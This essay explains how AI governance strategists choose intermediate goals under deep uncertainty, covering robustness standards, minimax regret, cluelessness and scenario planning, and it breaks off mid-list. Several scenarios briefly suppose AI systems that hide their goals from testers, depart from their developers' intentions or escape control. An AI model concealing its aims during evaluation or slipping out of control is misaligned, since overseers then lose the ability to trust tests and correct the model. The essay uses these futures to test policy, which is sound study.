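# Intermediate goals and milestones on the path to a safe AI transition

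## What an intermediate goal is and why strategists want one

AI governance is the study and practice of shaping how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, company policies, norms and institutions. Some people in the field study how humanity could avoid a catastrophe when AI systems far more powerful than today's arrive. They disagree about how a safe transition would end. Some want an international ban on AI beyond a certain level of capability, some want a single well-controlled AI system or agency to police everyone else, and others expect safety to come from defensive technology that outpaces attack. Because this disagreement is unresolved, strategists also look for nearer aims, which they call intermediate goals, and especially value those that would help under several of these plans.

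Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) defines transformative AI as software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition doesn't specify what kind of AI that would be. Muehlhauser noted that even a few narrow systems could qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and an unintended nuclear war followed. Superintelligence is a more demanding term, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

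A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models near the limit of current capability. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI.

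### From theory of victory to milestone

The broadest level of planning is the theory of victory, a term from military strategy. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) used the term for the main, high-level plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and reach lasting good outcomes. MichaelA and MaxRa ran the survey in late 2022 for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and most of it concerned the level below, intermediate goals.

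They described an intermediate goal as "more specific and directly actionable" than an aim such as reducing the risk of an existential AI accident, but less so than "a particular intervention". Their examples from global health and development were "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" and "improve literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa". A funder who adopts the vaccine goal knows which field to look in, but still has to choose between laboratories, clinical trials and promises to buy the finished vaccine.

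Aird and Aldred (2023), in *Intermediate goals for reducing risks from nuclear weapons*, added the condition that people care about an intermediate goal because reaching it might advance some higher goal. An intermediate goal can therefore lose its value if its link to the higher goal turns out to be weak. They also pointed out that a goal can be partly achieved. The first steps towards it may be easy and valuable, while fully achieving it may be hard or even harmful.

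An intervention is an action someone takes to reach the goal, such as a grant, a law or a hiring programme. Aird and Aldred's example is campaigning for the United States and Russia to renew the INF Treaty, which had banned their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. A milestone is an observable state of affairs, ideally with a date, that shows progress towards a goal. For the goal "keep model weights safe from theft", a milestone would be "by the end of 2027, an outside team has tried and failed to steal each large developer's weights", because people who disagree about much else could still agree on whether it had happened.

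### The Nunn–Lugar programme

One American programme from the end of the Cold War had all of this except a theory of victory, and managed without one. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it held more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of fissile material, and more than a million of its citizens worked at nuclear facilities. Muehlhauser's 2020 essay opens with the fear in 1991 that some of the weapons, material or experts would end up with terrorists or hostile states. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the problem. Ash Carter, later US defense secretary, and his co-authors wrote its best-known report and presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later in 1991, the senators introduced the law that created the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, usually called Nunn-Lugar.

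The aim was to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. The intermediate goal was to secure and dismantle the former Soviet arsenal. The intervention was to give hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific expertise to the states that had inherited it.

The milestones were counts. By 31 May 2013, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), the programme had deactivated 7,616 warheads and destroyed 926 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 498 ICBM silos. For each item the agency also gave the number that existed around 1994 and a target for 2018. The counts would be hard to interpret without those two figures. The 7,616 warheads were 82.2% of the target of 9,265, but only 57% of the 13,300 that existed at the start. The programme had also progressed unevenly, eliminating all 155 bombers on its list but only 197 of the 359 mobile missile launchers.

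The programme existed to lower the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, which no row of the scorecard measures. The warhead count is a fair substitute as long as fewer warheads in a collapsing state means less danger. That was easy to believe in 1991, even for people who didn't share a theory of victory for nuclear weapons. Someone who hoped to abolish the weapons and someone who trusted deterrence between two well-guarded arsenals had the same reason to fear a stolen warhead.

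Muehlhauser uses the case only to show that technology governance can have very large effects, and does not suggest that the risks from AI resemble those from nuclear weapons. It is also unclear how much credit the two foundations deserve for the result, because Muehlhauser quotes an account by Carter in which Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when the briefing took place.

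### How the idea entered AI strategy

Muehlhauser led AI governance work at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and was looking for the AI counterpart of securing the Soviet arsenal. In 2020 he reported that such goals were hard to identify. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might help if economic growth makes politics less zero-sum, or might leave too little time to prepare. The funder often passed over a goal because it did not know whether success would be good or bad, which Muehlhauser called sign uncertainty.

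A year later, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser named three bottlenecks that kept the funder from spending as quickly as it wanted. First, very few people shared its longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal, and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. He estimated that there were a few thousand longtermists in the world. The second bottleneck was a lack of the "strategic clarity" and forecasting ability needed to tell which intermediate goals were worth funding, or even which would do more good than harm. Third, it was hard to define research projects that could help answer that question if the people doing them did not think about AI from a longtermist standpoint.

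The three bottlenecks make one another worse. With a trusted list of goals, the funder could have paid anyone who pursued them well, whatever their views on the far future, and the shortage of longtermists would have mattered much less. But drawing up the list took research, and the third bottleneck made that research hard to hand to outsiders, so the same small group had to do it. Meanwhile, the funder paid mostly for research, training and scholarships, advice to governments and companies, and the few goals it had come to trust, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced AI system is safe.

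Strategic clarity here means understanding the situation well enough to see which nearer goals lead towards a good outcome. It differs from agreement among experts, which Muehlhauser said the funder could act without, though he took the lack of agreement as a sign that the underlying questions were hard. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and about whether anyone could make a broadly superhuman system of the current type reliably share human values.

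In *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's literature, Maas traces such splits to "strategic parameters". These are facts about the world that determine which policies would work, such as how soon advanced AI arrives, who builds it and how hard it is to control. People who make different assumptions about these parameters end up with different plans. Argument alone rarely changes their minds, because many of the parameters concern events that have not happened yet.

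This is why a nearer goal that several plans share is attractive. Someone who wants an international ban on superintelligence needs governments that can tell when a developer is getting close to it. So does someone who wants governments to help one careful project stay ahead. The two can work on this together now and postpone their disagreement until there is more evidence, and a funder who supports that work won't have wasted the money if one of the plans later looks unwise. A weakness of shared goals is that people may agree on them only while they stay vague.

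### Are such goals hard to find?

One commenter on the 2021 post did not accept that the search was difficult, writing that hardly anyone seemed to have tried. The commenter, who used the name weeatquince and advised British officials on long-term planning, expected a serious attempt to produce published lists of candidate goals, scenario exercises and efforts to build consensus. Weeatquince had seen very little of this, and staff at several research organisations had said that nobody was doing it.

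The commenter also proposed the goal of ensuring that people in positions of influence over AI are well equipped to make good decisions when a critical moment comes. This goal leads to specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software. The commenter expected few longtermists to object to the goal and said it had not been difficult to find.

Muehlhauser replied two days later that a fair amount of such work existed but was not public, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who was not already sympathetic to its conclusions. He added that even goals like the commenter's, which he paraphrased as making government "generically smarter about AI policy", lacked consensus. In some cases, critics thought such a goal would not matter much, rather than that it would be harmful.

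The commenter made the fuller case that October in *A practical guide to long-term planning* (2021). Institutions that plan well over decades nearly always work in stages, from a vision to a high-level target 10 to 30 years off, then to more detailed targets a few years ahead, and finally to actions. For example, Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, as amended in 2019, sets a target of net zero emissions by 2050. An expert committee recommends carbon budgets that look 5 to 15 years ahead, and the government then sets policies to meet them. The guide argues that longtermists could do the same by agreeing on a vision of a good world in 20 or 30 years and deriving ten-year targets from it.

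The method produces goals, but it may not settle which of them are worth having. In the climate example, emissions are measured in tonnes, and everyone who accepts the 2050 target also accepts that emitting fewer tonnes is progress. AI strategists have no such measure. Two of them could complete the same planning exercise, agree on the same vision, and still disagree about whether licensing AI developers moves the world towards it. Muehlhauser's reply is hard to check because the work he described was private, and an unpublished argument that persuaded few of its readers may have been weak.

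Research on nuclear risk gives the commenter some support. Aird and Aldred judged that evaluating a given set of intermediate goals is a well-defined, manageable task that doesn't require rare insight, and they were moderately confident in ranking some goals above others after what they called a fairly rushed job. They also found that for many goals it was unclear whether progress would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, even though the field had more than seven decades of history to study.

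Part of what the commenter had asked for was soon published. The Rethink Priorities survey collected views on 53 candidate goals from people who knew the field. Then, in April 2023, Muehlhauser returned to his remark about how hard such goals were to know. "Much has changed since then," he wrote on Open Philanthropy's website, and he listed 12 policy goals for the United States that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. They included tracking advanced chips, licensing the development of frontier models, and requiring developers to protect those models from theft and report certain incidents. He cautioned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that many experts opposed each of them, and that any of them could do net harm.

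A lack of consensus no longer holds back funding. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff of the renamed funder expected to direct around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from their main partner alone, and said they were short of people to make the grants. People still disagree about endpoints. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, finds that the policy objectives a person should work towards depend greatly on that person's view of how the transition could succeed. The search for common ground also continues under newer names. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, takes the term "low-regret" from decision-making under uncertainty, where it describes a choice that a person would have little cause to regret however events turn out.

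## What makes a goal robustly positive

Strategists can mean different things when they call a goal "low-regret" or "robust", and a goal may meet one sense of the term but not another. Simple arithmetic shows where these senses differ, starting with the value of a single grant.

### Doubts about reach, size and sign

A funder can separately doubt whether a goal is achievable, whether achieving it would matter much, and whether it would help or harm. Suppose the goal is a law requiring frontier developers to obtain a licence. Legislators may reject the law, or they may pass it and change little because developers already do what the licence requires. The law may also take full effect but push development into countries with weaker rules, leaving the world worse off.

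In a footnote to the 2020 essay, Muehlhauser gave an example of how this last doubt, sign uncertainty, makes a grant less cost-effective. In the example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, so the funder pays $25,000 a unit. If a third of the failures are harmful, the grant has a 40% chance of +100, a 40% chance of nothing and a 20% chance of −100. The expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units and the cost doubles to $50,000 a unit, even though success is as likely as before and twice as likely as harm.

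Halving the chance of success or the size of the benefit would have reduced the grant's expected value by just as much. But doubt about sign can make a grant's expected value negative, while the other two doubts can only shrink it towards zero. In the example, the expected value falls to zero if the chance of harm rises to 40%, and beyond that the funder would do better to keep the money. Muehlhauser's employer practised "hits-based giving", which means backing many long shots for a few large successes. Such a funder can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do damage. Muehlhauser added that this is normal cost-benefit analysis, and that sign uncertainty had come up more often in AI governance than in grants for technical research on AI alignment.

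The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. A common argument for choosing charities carefully is that the best ones do orders of magnitude more good than the average. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that, by the same reasoning, a few interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than the merely disappointing ones. In Muehlhauser's example, a harm of 200 units instead of 100 would wipe out the grant's expected value. If the harm were 1,000 units, the funder would need its probability to be under 4% just to break even, and few people can estimate a policy's side effects that precisely.

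### Four standards

Calculating a goal's expected value requires a single set of probabilities, and strategists don't agree on one. They try to get around this by looking for "robust" goals, but the word refers to at least four different standards. To state them, let V(g, s) be the payoff of goal g in future s, compared with doing nothing, so doing nothing always scores 0. Each worldview w gives every future a probability p(s | w). Someone with that worldview expects a payoff of E(g, w) = Σ p(s | w) × V(g, s), summed over all futures.

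- **Good in every future:** V(g, s) > 0 for every s. Whatever happens, the world is better off for having reached the goal.
- **Good in expectation under every worldview:** E(g, w) > 0 for every w. Some people may see a future in which the goal does harm, but all of them expect it to help on balance.
- **Least worst regret:** the regret of g in future s is the best payoff that any available option gives in s, minus V(g, s). Find each option's largest regret across the futures, and choose the option for which this figure is smallest.
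- **Good in expectation on one's own mixture of beliefs:** Σ m(w) × E(g, w) > 0, where m(w) is the weight a person gives to each worldview and the weights add up to 1. The person blends the worldviews into one set of odds and asks whether the goal helps on average.

A goal that is good in every future is also good in expectation under every worldview, provided the worldviews differ only on how likely each future is. A goal that is good under every worldview is also good under any mixture of them. Neither implication holds in reverse. Least worst regret instead compares options with one another, so one always comes out best, even if all of them are bad.

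"Robustly positive" best fits the every-future and every-worldview standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase a little more loosely in the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a summary written for an online reading group, he recommended projects that are good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and that respond well to extra effort.

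### A worked example

The table below applies the standards to three invented goals in three invented futures. The last three columns give each goal's average payoff under different odds for Futures 1, 2 and 3.

| Option | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Worst regret | Equal odds | Odds 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Odds 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal P | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
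| Goal Q | −1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Goal R | 6 | −9 | −3 | 17 | −2 | −4.8 | 1.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best available payoffs in the three futures are 6, 8 and 4. P falls short of them by 4, 5 and 0, so its worst regret is 5, the lowest of any goal in the table. P is also the only goal that never does harm. If the three futures are equally likely, P and Q both average 3, and a cautious person would choose P.

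If Future 2 is the likely one, however, Q averages 5 and P still averages 3, so a robust goal can have a lower expected benefit than the alternative. Someone who holds those odds and still picks P gives up two units of expected benefit to be sure of doing no harm.

Suppose that only two worldviews deserve attention, one that gives Future 1 a probability of 0.6 and another that gives Future 2 a probability of 0.6. P and Q are good in expectation under both. R is not, since its expected value is a gain of 1.2 under one and a loss of 4.8 under the other. Whether Q is robustly positive depends on which worldviews are considered, though. Anyone who gives Future 1 a probability below two-thirds will expect Q to help, however they divide the rest, but someone who gives it 90% and splits the remainder evenly will expect Q to do harm. A person who gives the original two worldviews equal weight gets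 averages of 2.8 for P, 3.2 for Q and −1.8 for R, and so chooses Q.

One commenter in the reading group thought Bostrom's advice sounded like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that decision theorists usually count as a mistake. The commenter also suggested a reason to choose P even when one's own odds favour Q. People tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, so fragile projects look better on paper than they are. The table partly supports this defence. If Q's true payoff in Future 1 were −10 instead of −1, its average at equal odds would drop from 3 to 0, but at the odds that favour Future 2 it would still beat P, by 3.2 to 3.

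A second defence is that several parties may have to act together. A foundation that spends its own money can act on its own mixture of beliefs and fund Q, but a coalition that includes the person who is 90% sure of Future 1 can't fund Q without losing that member, and P may be the most it can agree on.

### For and against regret

Planners of power grids and flood defences often use least worst regret, also called minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give two reasons for its popularity. It needs no probabilities, so a public body can follow a fixed procedure and avoid any suspicion of favouring one firm. It also focuses on the futures in which the choice makes a difference. By contrast, under the older minimax cost rule, planners pick the option with the lowest worst-case cost, so one disastrous scenario can decide the choice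 even if all the options do about equally badly in it. Anderson and Zachary compared the rules on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with minimax cost.

The main objection is that options nobody would choose can change the result. If R is removed, the best payoff in Future 1 falls from 6 to 2. P's worst regret stays at 5, but Q's drops from 7 to 3, so Q wins. The rule does not pick R, whose worst regret is 17, yet including R changes which of the other two wins. Anderson and Zachary prove that people can exploit this. If an option is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario, someone can make it win by adding another option with suitably chosen costs. The rule can also produce circular preferences, where a planner who compares options in pairs prefers y to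 x, z to y and x to z.

They also show that any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and ignores irrelevant options is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner who wants to use regrets without probabilities therefore has to accept that irrelevant options can affect the choice. For the same reason, "low-regret" is an incomplete description of an AI policy until its author says which rival policies were considered.

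The choice of futures also matters. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, studied how Britain's grid operator decided how much generating capacity to buy for the winter of 2019–20. Across the operator's 19 scenarios, least worst regret gave 47.8 gigawatts. Two extreme scenarios, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, determined that number. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. This did little harm here because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced, and treating all 19 as equally likely would have given 48.0 gigawatts. Zachary proved that two scenarios always determine the answer when the decision is a single quantity and the cost curves are convex.

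A choice between separate goals has no such guarantee, but something similar happens in the table, where deleting Future 3 doesn't change any of the worst regrets. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. In AI strategy, this would give a lot of influence to whoever writes the most extreme scenario, so it matters how planners generate futures.

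### Choosing when nobody knows the odds

People who study such decisions call this condition deep uncertainty. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) uses a definition from an encyclopedia of operations research, which says that people face deep uncertainty when they can list several plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood, or when they know only that they don't know. The first description fits AI strategists fairly well, and the second may too.

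One response is to guess the probabilities as well as one can and then maximise expected value, as the philosopher John Broome advised on climate policy. Mogensen and Thorstad, who cite Broome, worry that a policy can be best according to a person's best guess but disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Someone who gives Future 1 a probability of 0.8 and splits the rest evenly would choose R, which has an expected value of 3.6 units against P's 2.3. But if the evidence is equally consistent with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, R could just as well have an expected value of −4.8.

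Robert Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, goes further and warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and even dangerous in a fast-changing world. RDM uses computers to test plans against a very large number of futures. An earlier paper by Lempert and colleagues, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote, called a strategy robust if it does fairly well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. That comparison is usually a measure of regret, so the problem of irrelevant options returns.

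Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed bar, where a planner decides in advance what counts as good enough and chooses the option that clears the bar across the widest range of possibilities. With a bar of 2, P clears it in all three futures and Q in two of them, whether or not R is on the list. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret by arguing that today's decision makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that irrelevant options don't affect the choice. They add that a fixed bar suits decisions about catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but in that case its regret score would be zero.

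Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that the fixed bar also has a problem, because saying that a goal does well across a "wide" range of futures requires measuring the range, which comes close to assigning probabilities. If the bar is 5, Q clears it in one of three futures. If we divide Future 2 into three variants with the same payoffs, Q clears it in three of five, although nothing about the world has changed.

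The every-future standard avoids that trap, because dividing a future into variants can't turn a gain into a loss. But it has the opposite problem: for any goal, a critic with enough imagination can describe a future in which it does harm, so no goal passes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, offers a way to limit which futures count. Helping an old woman across a road changes who meets whom, and so which children are born, and one of them might become a murderous dictator. But not helping her might equally well have that result. Each such story has an equally plausible counterpart, so the two cancel out in expected value. By the same reasoning, a planner can leave out a future if its only story of harm has an equally plausible counterpart in which not pursuing the goal does the harm.

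Greaves calls these cases simple cluelessness and contrasts them with complex cluelessness. In complex cases, there are reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects would tend to be better than another's, different reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two sets. The reasons are of different kinds, so they can't simply cancel. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they may also change the size of the population, for better or worse. The same problem arises in Muehlhauser's question about whether Western regulation would lower catastrophic risk or give the lead to less careful states.

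Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one. She considers three rules for acting on such a set, and the two worldviews in the table show how the rules differ.

- Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option beats it on every set of odds. P and Q are both permissible. R and doing nothing are not, because P beats each of them on both sets.
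- Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option beats it on any set of odds. Then nothing is permissible, including doing nothing, since P wins on one set and Q on the other.
- Under the third rule, R and doing nothing are still ruled out, but there is no fact of the matter about whether P or Q is permissible. Greaves thinks this comes closest to explaining why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

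So even someone who can't settle on odds has reason to reject R and to do something rather than nothing, but no reason to prefer P to Q. Greaves also questions how deep the problem goes. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people live with the arbitrariness without much distress. A sceptic would add that a rational person settles on some odds and acts on them, and Greaves allows that this may be right.

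### Vague, weak and badly matched goals

The standards work only if everyone is scoring the same goal, but people often interpret agreeable-sounding goals differently. For example, a goal called "take AI seriously" could mean either Q or R. Someone certain of Future 1 takes it to mean R and expects 6 units of benefit. Someone certain of Future 2 takes it to mean Q and expects 8. Both would call the goal positive in a survey. But R does 9 units of harm in Future 2 and Q does 1 unit of harm in Future 1, so neither version is positive in both futures. Settling on one version before anyone scores it, with enough detail that a critic could say what the goal leaves out, avoids this problem. Some goals will then lose support that existed only because people read them differently.

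Weak goals are harder to identify, because a goal with a benefit of 0.1 in every future is positive in every future, under every worldview and on every mixture of beliefs. The regret standard does show how weak it is, since its worst regret is 7.9, barely below the 8 for doing nothing. A threshold above zero would also rule it out, and funders already use one when they require a minimum benefit per dollar. Without such a threshold, a search for goals that nobody objects to will tend to find goals that change nothing, because a policy strong enough to help a great deal in one future is often strong enough to hurt in another. If pursuing the weak goal also uses staff time worth 0.2 units, it is worse than doing nothing in all three futures.

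The payoff table also assumes that the odds of each future don't depend on what anyone does. Anderson and Zachary make the same assumption but note that real decisions can be self-reinforcing, since a choice may bring about the conditions that suit it. This could easily happen in AI governance. A government that prepares for a race with a rival state may make the race more likely, and the preparation will then look wise. To account for this, a strategist has to let the odds depend on the goal as well as the worldview, written p(s | w, g), and compare the overall outcome with that of doing nothing. A goal can improve every future in the table and still do harm if it makes a much worse future more likely.

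Goals that are each robustly positive may not be robustly positive together, because they can interact. Licensing and strict security for model weights might each be good in every future, but both raise the cost of being a frontier developer, and together they might leave only one or two companies in the field. Someone who fears concentrated power could support either policy alone but oppose adopting both.

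The decision rule can cause the same problem even when the goals don't interact. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, building a project costs 3 in scenario A and nothing in scenario B, while skipping it costs nothing in A and 4 in B. The worst case is 3 for building and 4 for skipping, so a planner who minimises the worst cost, or the worst regret, builds it. If the planner has two such projects and their costs add up, the worst case is 8 for building neither, 6 for building both and 4 for building just one. The planner therefore builds only one, though each looked worthwhile alone. A planner who minimised expected cost would build both if scenario A had less than a four-in-seven chance, and neither if it had more.

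## Testing goals against different futures

Every standard of robustness needs a list of futures, and whether a goal passes may depend on which futures are listed. Planners in other fields make such lists through scenario planning, in which they describe several plausible futures and check how a plan does in each. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, recommends this method because forecasting has worked poorly for AI. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasts from the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. A later tournament brought AI experts and skilled forecasters together for months, but their estimates of extinction risk from AI didn't converge.

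To test a goal with scenarios, a planner chooses the uncertain factors that matter most, combines them into distinct futures, works out what pursuing the goal would lead to in each, and revises the goal where it fails.

### Choosing and combining the factors

Convergence Analysis gives an example with two factors. One is when we get artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. It might arrive in about five years, in about 20, or not within any period that matters for planning. The other factor is whether making AI safe is easy, moderately hard or very hard. Together they give nine possible futures. Considering timing alone, a late arrival looks better than an early one. But if safety is easy, an early arrival may be better because the benefits come sooner. A goal such as slowing AI development could therefore help in some of the nine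 futures and do harm in others, which a planner who looks at one factor at a time would miss.

The number of possible futures grows quickly with each added factor. Hua and Belfield studied whether EU competition law would stay enforceable as AI develops. Their factors produce 486 combinations, and they ended up judging the law against each factor separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors, which produce more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used software to find four clusters in the answers, which became their scenarios. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do, and that people turned to scenarios because experts predict poorly.

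Most teams cut the list by judgement. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought them less relevant to policymakers, though not unlikely. These are the futures in which restricting open-weight models would give up their benefits and prevent little harm, so a test against this set would favour restriction.

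### The UK government's five scenarios

British officials have a common set to work from, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It rests on six "critical uncertainties":

- how capable AI becomes
- how widely companies, countries and the public can build or use the best models
- whether AI stays under control and how well criminals exploit it
- how much people and firms use AI
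- how far it replaces workers
- how far states cooperate

The office scores each from 1 to 5, with 1 and 5 marking the limits of what it considers plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means systems much more capable than those of mid-2026.

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In the June 2026 update, the office kept many of the themes but rewrote every scenario. It now treats job losses as a separate uncertainty, because wide use of AI needn't mean that AI replaces workers. It renamed "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively even if progress slows. "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier", and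 its capability score fell from 3 to 1. In "Transformation Economy", formerly "AI Disrupts the Workforce", the adoption score rose from 3 to 5.

The update also merged two scenarios about AI that departs from its developers' intentions into one, "Take-Off", which scores 1 for both security and cooperation. That made room for a new, more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth".

Suppose, for example, that a British planner proposes as a goal that the government test every frontier model before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. The table summarises the office's five scenarios and adds an illustrative judgement of the goal's effect in each.

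| Scenario | The world in 2030 | What the testing goal does |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI beats people at a minority of mental tasks, few firms have integrated it, and defences contain most harms | Works, but prevents little |
| Open Frontier | Capability is as in Slow Burn, but many companies and countries compete at the frontier and open-weight models have nearly caught up | Misses developers who never signed, and cannot recall a model that anyone can download |
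| Augmented Growth | AI matches most people at most mental tasks, and allies share safety standards but struggle to confirm compliance | Helps a good deal, because tests show whether a model meets the standards |
| Transformation Economy | Capability is as in Augmented Growth, many office workers lose their jobs, and Britain depends more on the United States | Lasts only while American companies choose to cooperate |
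| Take-Off | AI beats experts at virtually all mental tasks, the United States controls access, and leading systems hide their goals | May lose access to the models, or pass a model that conceals its aims |

The goal does no obvious harm in any of the futures, but it depends on a few friendly developers whose models behave the same in tests as in use. A revised version might have the government test important open-weight models whoever built them, seek an access agreement with Washington, and pay for research on detecting hidden aims. That version costs more, and in Slow Burn the extra money buys very little, so the planner has to test the revised goal against the same futures.

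The scenarios suit this kind of test because they leave out any action by the British government, so planners can add their own. But the office doesn't say how likely each one is, and the five scenarios leave gaps. AI that beats experts at nearly everything appears only in Take-Off, alongside an arms race. This means planners can't use the set to test a goal that would help if such AI arrived slowly under an international agreement, which is the future many treaty advocates are working toward.

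In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) instead criticise the British set for exploring possible worlds without working out what a government must be able to do in them. They assembled 28 crisis scenarios across four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. To avoid selecting scenarios by preference, they fixed three yes-or-no factors for each threat in advance and looked for scenarios to fit every combination. They then asked whether a given government capability would be needed in each scenario, whether officials could improvise it, and how much it would help.

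Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and the ability to contain AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. A government that looked only for broadly useful capabilities could neglect the ones that matter most in a few severe crises. Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat the ranking as tentative. They had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves, and gave each capability at most two ratings.

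### Scenario scrutiny

A planner can also test a proposal against a single future in much more detail. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, explains how in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025). The proposer writes a plausible story in which the proposal improves the world. At every step, they ask what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody has an obvious better move they aren't making. Being unable to write such a story is a strong warning sign, but having one is only a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder must submit when bidding for a contract.

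The group found a gap in its own plan this way. It was writing a story about how the US government should act, and wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Each country would have reason to look for a way out of the agreement, so each would need to check on the other, but much of the technology for doing so did not exist. The group went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it. This also changed what the group wanted governments to do now, which gave it an intermediate goal.

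Another example from the group is a law that makes developers liable for harm their AI causes. In the story, an American company in 2027 has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be misaligned, meaning it may pursue aims its developers did not intend. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it gives up its lead if it stops. Liability changes little about that choice. The group accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could write a different story, in which the courts still function and the law works as intended. For a modest policy, the group suggests imagining a future in which the policy matters, then asking how much the writer had to change the most likely future to produce it.

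Every event added to a story makes it less likely to come true, but often makes it more convincing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and cites the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them. A story also doesn't show which details its writer is sure of. The group's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions. One reader objected that the equilibrium question assumes leaders pursue their countries' interests, when some act on ego or whim. The group allows for leaders who misjudge their interests, but only if the writer explains why they do.

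### Which US policies survive

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh applied this kind of scrutiny to what the US government could do within two or three years. Most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with the essay. Marsh was entirely comfortable with only a few policies and described two of them.

The first is a joint select committee of Congress on AGI. It would be small, might last two years, and would have its own expert staff and the power to summon company leaders and obtain confidential information. The second is a government registry of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them. The government would also prepare equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models and prevents it from training new ones. With that equipment, an agreement to stop training wouldn't require anyone to unplug the chips that earn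 AI companies most of their revenue.

Marsh expects both policies to help in a wide range of futures. Legislators who understand AI can make better decisions whether or not China agrees to a deal. The chip work keeps a deal possible without committing the United States to one, and it gets harder as the number of chips grows and China builds its own supply chain. Marsh concedes that adding experts to the government could help an administration concentrate power, but considers this a minor drawback.

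Five other policies did not come through so clearly:

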